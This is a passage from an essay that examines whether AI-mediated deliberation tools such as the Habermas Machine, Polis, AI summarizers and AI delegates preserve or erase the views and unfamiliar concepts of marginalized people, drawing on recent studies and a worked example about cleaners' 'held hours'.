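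Hummel also gives a case that meets his standard, the American system NarxCare, which scores patients' risk of misusing opioids. A 2021 study of one of its measures found that the patients the measure over-flagged were more likely to report disability, poor health and severe pain. These patients knew something relevant that the score got wrong, and he concludes that the system does them an epistemic injustice.

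By the same standard, the filter audit documents unequal treatment but does not yet show its cause. Khanna and Li's history of colonial language policy helps explain why the lack of Javanese text might be unjust as well as inconvenient. Mollema and Ramsoomair offer hypotheses that still need testing.

Hummel recognizes that his own demand is risky. Patients with fibromyalgia have symptoms that established tests do not detect, so a doctor who accepted only test results would repeat the injustice she was supposed to look for.

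### A concept that nobody nearby has

Language models may also give people concepts that those around them lack. Kate Harps, the secretary who at first blamed herself for her boss's behavior, began to see it differently only at a public meeting. A woman in her position today could describe the behavior to a chatbot and learn what other women call it, even if everyone she knows thinks she is making a fuss. The training text of a large model includes disability memoirs and transgender forums that few of its users will read, though filters may have removed some of this material.

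Kay and colleagues suggest that chatbots could offer isolated people other interpretations of their experiences, stories from history and, with permission, accounts from other users. The Taiwanese chatbot that Chen and colleagues built for LGBTQ+ people already does something similar, using a community's own ideas. To test whether a model could help form a new concept, researchers could train one only on text from before 1974, give it the women's stories from the Cornell speak-out, and see how it interprets them.

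A chatbot can also pass on bad concepts. If a lonely man asks why women reject him, it might offer the "black pill", the incel belief that unattractive men have no chance with women, which would seem to fit his experience. A model that offered several interpretations, and explained what would count against each, would be safer than one that offered only the closest match.

A chatbot also can't easily tell a user how common her problem is. Its answer that many women report the same thing depends on who chose to write about it online. Farley's students were better evidence of how common harassment was because they had not signed up to discuss it. Kay and colleagues accept that talking to AI is no substitute for the gatherings where marginalized groups develop their ideas. With only a chatbot, Harps might have learned the right term without meeting anyone who could help her do something about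 her problem.

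## Does AI-mediated deliberation widen or narrow the blind spots?

A chatbot like the one Kate Harps might have consulted helps one person at a time. Developers now also build AI systems that mediate between people. Such a system might translate what participants say, moderate their discussion, summarize thousands of comments, draft a statement for the group, or speak for someone who is absent.

These jobs give the system different amounts of control over people's words. A moderator that invites a quiet person to speak leaves her account unchanged, while a system that drafts the group's conclusion determines which parts of her account are included. A civilization-wide inquiry would probably need help with all five jobs, because billions of people can't take turns speaking, but a language model can read many contributions at once.

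### Translators and moderators

*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (Sharoff, 2026) describes iDem, an EU-funded project that uses AI to simplify official language for people with intellectual disabilities, older people and migrants. The project found that 92 to 96 percent of the sentences it assessed in European Parliament and United Nations documents needed simplifying. Many people therefore can't follow the discussion well enough to join it, even if the other participants would treat them fairly.

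Sharoff also wants language models to turn personal stories into the structured arguments that institutions expect. This could get officials to listen to a cleaner whose story they would otherwise ignore. But it could also trim her testimony to fit the audience, automating what Dotson calls smothering. Suppose she writes that she keeps 30 hours a week free for the company and gets 20 hours of work. If the model describes the other ten as "hours off", it repeats the mistake built into the company's forms. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, reports a similar problem with summaries of multilingual discussions, which often adopt the framing of majority-language speakers.

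Translating an institution's language for the people it affects is fairly safe. When the translation goes the other way, those people should be able to correct it, and officials should see their original words beside it.

Moderation is a more promising use of AI, since human moderators often let a few people dominate and software can measure speaking time exactly. *Conversational agents enhance women's contribution in online debates* reports that women in Afghanistan contributed more when an AI system moderated. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) ran a randomized trial of an assistant that suggested messages during divisive political chats. When one person had the assistant, the other rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let opponents express their views. Their policy positions did not change, so the assistant apparently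 improved the conversation without steering it.

Participants in that trial could edit or ignore every suggestion. That condition is worth keeping, because an assistant that automatically made a cleaner sound calmer would hide how badly the schedule affects her. Women in the Tamil Nadu village assemblies also found that equal speaking time doesn't guarantee an answer. An AI moderator could help by keeping a list of unanswered questions and putting them back to the group.

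### How the Habermas Machine works

Researchers have studied one drafting system in particular detail. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher, uses two language models to look for common ground:

1. Up to five people each write an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. One model writes many candidate statements for the group, perhaps 32.
3. The other model predicts, from each person's opinion, how she would rank the candidates.
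4. The system combines these predicted rankings as if they were votes, and shows the group the leading candidates.
5. The participants rank the candidates themselves and write critiques of the winner.
6. The system uses the critiques to write new candidates and repeats the simulated election.
7. The participants rank the revised statements, then choose between the original winner and the revised one.

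Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested the system with 5,734 participants in the United Kingdom. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators in 56 percent of cases, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*. They judged the AI's statements clearer and better at presenting the majority position, but not significantly better or worse at including the minority position. The overall preference was small, and the system's larger advantage was speed, as it took seconds while human mediators took several minutes.

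In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) assess what they and their coworkers learned from the system. Groups were less divided after using it. The first statements weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to the number of people who held them, and the revised statements gave minority opinions more than proportional weight.

This is encouraging for people who are outnumbered, but "minority" here meant only the side with fewer people in a small group. If four cleaners discuss their schedule with one manager, the manager is the minority. The finding therefore can't show that the system favors people with less power. Including minority views in the text also didn't necessarily mean that they influenced the other participants. Sharoff notes that people's own views tended to move toward the majority position.

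The researchers measured the weight of each side with text embeddings, which represent passages as numbers so a computer can compare their meaning. An embedding can show that a statement resembles a dissenter's opinion overall, but it is much less useful for checking whether the statement kept the one concept her argument depends on.

### How an unfamiliar concept loses

Suppose four office workers and one cleaner are discussing what their company should do about shifts. The cleaner calls the ten unpaid hours she keeps free "held hours", a term her colleagues have never heard. The system predicts how strongly each person would agree with two statements, on a scale from 1 to 7.

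| Statement | Each office worker | Cleaner | Average | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The company should communicate better about shifts" | 6 | 3 | 5.4 | 3 |
| "The company should pay for held hours" | 4 | 7 | 4.6 | 4 |

The Habermas Machine turns such scores into rankings and can combine them with the Schulze method, a voting rule that compares candidates in pairs. The familiar statement wins by four to one. As long as four of the five people rank it first, it would win even if the other 31 candidates all mentioned held hours, and adding more candidates would not change this.

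The system predicted that the office workers would like the idea of held hours less than the winner, based on what they wrote before they had heard of held hours. They have not considered the idea themselves, and if the system shows them only the winner, they will never know there was an alternative. Selecting for endorsement in this way favors ideas that people already have.

A different way of combining the scores could reverse the result. Averaging them still favors the familiar statement, but a predecessor of the Habermas Machine was also tried with a rule that considers only the least satisfied person. That rule would choose the statement about held hours, because its lowest score is 4 and the familiar statement's is 3. It would equally protect a single person whose objection was unreasonable. Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg warned in a 2025 letter to *Science* that different procedures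 can generate "very different collective choices from the same inputs" (quoted in Pearce, *What if everybody argued at the same time?*).

The critique round gives the cleaner a second chance. She could object that the winning statement leaves out the ten hours a week she spends on call without pay. A revised statement could explain this before proposing a remedy, and would beat the original if two of the office workers also preferred it. Minority opinions gained extra weight after critiques in 2024, which suggests that this could work. But the revision might say only that the company should "communicate better, including about availability", which mentions her complaint without saying that the company owes her anything.

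### Several statements instead of one

Sara Fish, Paul Gölz and colleagues proposed *generative social choice*, which uses a language model and voting theory to produce a slate of statements. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026), in *HABERMOLT*, credit it with guarantees that the slate represents people's opinions proportionally. Under a common standard of proportionality, if *n* people produce a slate of *k* statements, any group of at least

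*n*/*k*

people who agree on a statement is entitled to one that represents them. In a company with 1,000 employees, 100 cleaners who all want pay for held hours would get their statement on a slate of ten. A slate of five would require 200 of them.

A group that makes up 0.5 percent of humanity would need a slate of 200 statements. That is a lot to read, but much less than billions of comments. A slate also doesn't produce a decision, so it suits gathering ideas better than choosing among them.

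Polis, an open-source platform used in Taiwan's vTaiwan consultations, can work without merging people's statements. Participants write short statements and vote on one another's, and the software groups people who vote alike. The cleaner's statement would stay exactly as she wrote it, and the votes might show that many other cleaners agree with her. But Polis gives people little chance to discuss their reasons, so an office worker who doesn't understand "held hours" might vote against paying for them without ever hearing the term explained.

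In the 2026 assessment, Tessler and colleagues suggest reaching larger populations in stages. A thousand residents could start at 100 virtual tables of ten. The system would draft a statement for each table, then one for each cluster of ten tables, then one for everybody. They argue that this would make errors easier to find because people could inspect the statements at every stage.

The process could also remove a small group's idea at the first stage. If 100 of the residents are cleaners and one sits at each table, each cleaner is outnumbered nine to one, and all 100 tables could drop held hours. If the cleaners fill ten tables instead, those tables will probably keep the idea, and so will their cluster if the tables stay together. The idea could still lose by nine clusters to one in the final round. To prevent both losses, the organizers would have to seat cleaners together at the start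 and publish several statements at the end.

Deliberation among 10 billion people in groups of ten would take ten rounds. Even if an unusual point had a 90 percent chance of surviving each round, it would reach the end only about 35 percent of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35).

### Do AI summaries leave people out?

Weinberg reports that AI helped the city of Fort Collins, Colorado, analyze more than 4,000 long responses about a disputed land-use issue. An overworked official might otherwise have skimmed them. But a tool can be accurate on average and still miss the comments that matter most. In Weinberg's hypothetical example, 200 of 10,000 comments on a transit plan concern its effects on one immigrant neighborhood, and the summary groups them under "community impact".

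*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 language models for this problem. In one part of the study, each model summarized 1,000 Americans' opinions about tariffs and another 1,000 about how AI was changing their lives. A separate model, trained on people's ratings of summaries, scored from 0 to 1 how well the summaries represented each opinion.

Opinions from people who thought they differed from most Americans scored lower, by up to 0.08 for tariffs and about 0.02 for AI. Most models also did worse at representing opinions that software identified as unusual in content, by an average of 0.03 for tariffs and 0.04 for AI. When the researchers divided opinions at random instead, the difference was only 0.001 or 0.002.

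These gaps are small, but an average can hide serious omissions. A gap of 0.08 could mean that every minority opinion was represented slightly less well, or that about one in six lost half a point while the rest lost nothing. The scores are also rough, since the model's scores correlated only moderately with people's judgments (about 0.48).

The two kinds of minority hardly overlapped, and neither is the same as a marginalized social position. For example, the software picked out one person who used AI to help ferment kombucha. A cleaner who makes a common complaint about money and believes that most people agree with her would not count as a minority by either measure. A better test for a moral forum would be to recruit people from particular social positions and ask them to mark the point that a summary must keep.

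Weinberg would bar AI summarizers from public deliberations unless independent tests showed that they preserved uncommon views about as well as people do. This condition is sensible because human summarizers leave things out too. Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, proposes tracing each clause of a summary to the comments behind it. The system would test each link by removing a comment, regenerating the clause and checking what changed. Participants could challenge clauses that misrepresented them, and people from poorly represented groups would get more challenges per round.

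The proposal still needs a trial. Its measure of erasure relies on text similarity, which might treat "hours off" as an adequate match for "held hours". The right to challenge a clause is therefore the more important safeguard, provided the cleaner has time to read the summary.

### Sending an AI in one's place

A cleaner who can't promise an assembly several weekends might benefit more from an AI delegate, which could interview her between shifts and then take part in discussions on her behalf. Habermolt, the public platform that Low and colleagues built, works this way. Its agents keep a written memory of what their users tell them and can join discussions without asking first. They write opinions and candidate statements and rank the statements other agents propose, and users can correct any of this afterward.

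Agents working only from memory tended to sound alike. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. Opinions were more varied when the agent had interviewed its user about the topic, though there were only 33 such opinions. Longer memories did not make opinions more distinctive. The platform's method for choosing a consensus statement was the most representative of the ten compared, but two AI judges rated its statements only 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for how easy they were to act on. Statements that every agent could accept tended to be generic.

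Only 8 of 91 users revised an opinion their agent had submitted. Some of the other 83 may never have read what their agent wrote, so the lack of revisions does not show that all 83 were satisfied.

When a model has little information about the person it represents, its default tendencies may shape what it writes. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale et al., 2026) compared AI-written comments on 558 U.S. federal rulemakings with the comments people had submitted. Arguments from experience made up 5.8 percent of people's claims but 0.8 percent of those by GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model. People opposed a proposal outright in 30.4 percent of their claims, and GPT-5-mini did so in 5.1 percent. Most of the models, all from GPT-5's generation or earlier, agreed least with labor unions, and asking them to write as particular kinds of commenters did not remove this skew. Unions' positions were also unpopular with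 other human commenters, but the models agreed with unions even less than those commenters did.

In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) tested newer models as delegates. In 1,000 discussions on behalf of simulated people, the delegates always agreed by the first round in which they could stop. Such quick agreement provides little of the epistemic friction that Medina wants. The researchers then made the delegates divide a fixed budget, so that giving more to one priority meant giving less to another.

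Each AI delegate sent one message per round, but influence remained unequal. In nearly 6,000 simulated budget discussions, a person's preferences had more effect when their delegate wrote longer messages, cooperated less, asked for specific amounts or spoke later. Delegates that used Claude Opus 5 also had more influence than those that used any of the other four models, and delegates that used Mistral Large had less. A world assembly that let people bring their own delegates could therefore reward those who could afford better models or knew how to instruct them.

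The researchers also asked 746 Americans to try three methods of dividing a budget. Average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 when participants joined the discussion themselves, 6.9 when a delegate spoke for them, and 6.1 when a single AI system interviewed them and wrote the policy. Participants considered delegates about as fair as taking part directly, but taking part directly meant talking to four AI agents, so the experiment did not compare delegates with discussion among people. When the researchers asked about the choice between those two, opinion split evenly.

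An AI delegate is likely to be most useful to people who would otherwise have no voice. It should interview them about the topic, get their approval before its contribution counts, and use the same model and word limit as other delegates. If organizers used delegates instead of moving a meeting to a time when cleaners could come, they would be replacing people who could speak for themselves.

### Agreement without meeting

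People who use the Habermas Machine do not talk to one another directly, and the group need not know who wrote which opinion. Anonymity would have protected Lou Edelman, whose employer threatened to sue her if she repeated her accusation. But without direct conversation, Harps would not have heard Edelman's story and realized that their problems were alike. A system that returns only a common statement can hide the pattern that people need to see to develop a concept.

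In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, Palomo Hernández (2025) similarly criticizes the system's design for overemphasizing agreement, confining people to a private space and reducing their part to producing and rating opinions. Henrik Skaug Sætra adds in *Computation and Deliberation* (Communications of the ACM) that disagreements and emotional responses help people understand what others value. People gain much of this understanding while they talk, so a good final statement can't replace the conversation.

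Tessler and colleagues reply in their 2026 assessment that common ground can include a clear account of remaining disagreements, and that the AI's drafts are proposals for people to accept or reject. This answers part of the criticism, since the office workers could endorse a statement that they disagree about whether the company should pay for held hours. But the system would have to search for such statements, and one that selects whatever people will endorse most strongly may select a bland agreement instead.

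AI drafting can also reveal disagreement that an organization would rather not publicize. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) describes simulated discussions among lawmakers from six Swiss parties. The AI's short statements generally covered more of the range of views within a party than the party's official press releases did, though the advantage varied by party. Press releases set a low standard, since parties write them to look united, and real lawmakers might have disagreed in ways the simulation missed.

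### Who stays away, and who owns the system

Some people won't take part if AI runs the discussion. Sharoff cites a study of 1,850 people in Germany, who were less willing to join deliberation that AI facilitated, especially if they were skeptical of AI. In the pluralistic agents experiment, people with more positive attitudes toward AI were more satisfied with all three methods. Gender and race made little difference to which method people preferred, but everyone had already agreed to take part. If the people who decline include many whom automated systems have treated badly, such as patients whom NarxCare wrongly flagged, the discussion will lose what they know. Organizers should offer a human-run alternative whose contributions count equally.

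Too much trust can also be a problem. According to MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025)*, Cohen and Kugelberg worry that participants may trust the Habermas Machine because they misunderstand the choices behind it. Participants saw its statements as more impartial than those of human mediators. But someone chose the voting rule, and in the held-hours example that choice decided which statement won. Publishing the rule and the losing statements would let the cleaner see why hers lost and argue for it again.

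A cleaner may also have reason to distrust the system's predictions about her. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that language models may predict preferences less accurately for people who write in nonstandard English or another language. They suggest letting participants inspect and correct the predictions during the discussion. This would help her fix a wrong prediction if the interface made the error easy to spot.

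Weinberg points out that a few private companies control most of the infrastructure for AI-mediated deliberation, and that public bodies often lack the staff to audit it. A company could change the model halfway through an inquiry, or stop offering it. *Bringing AI participation down to scale* (Moats and Ganguly, 2025) reviews ten projects that OpenAI funded to design public participation in AI. It finds that the projects shared several largely unspoken assumptions, and it encourages other kinds of participation, perhaps from outside the technology industry.

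For the cleaners, that could mean comparing their accounts on a system they control before the company joins the discussion. They could agree on what "held hours" means and submit a definition that the common forum's software may translate but not rewrite. The company would then have to answer their claim, even if it owned the forum's system.
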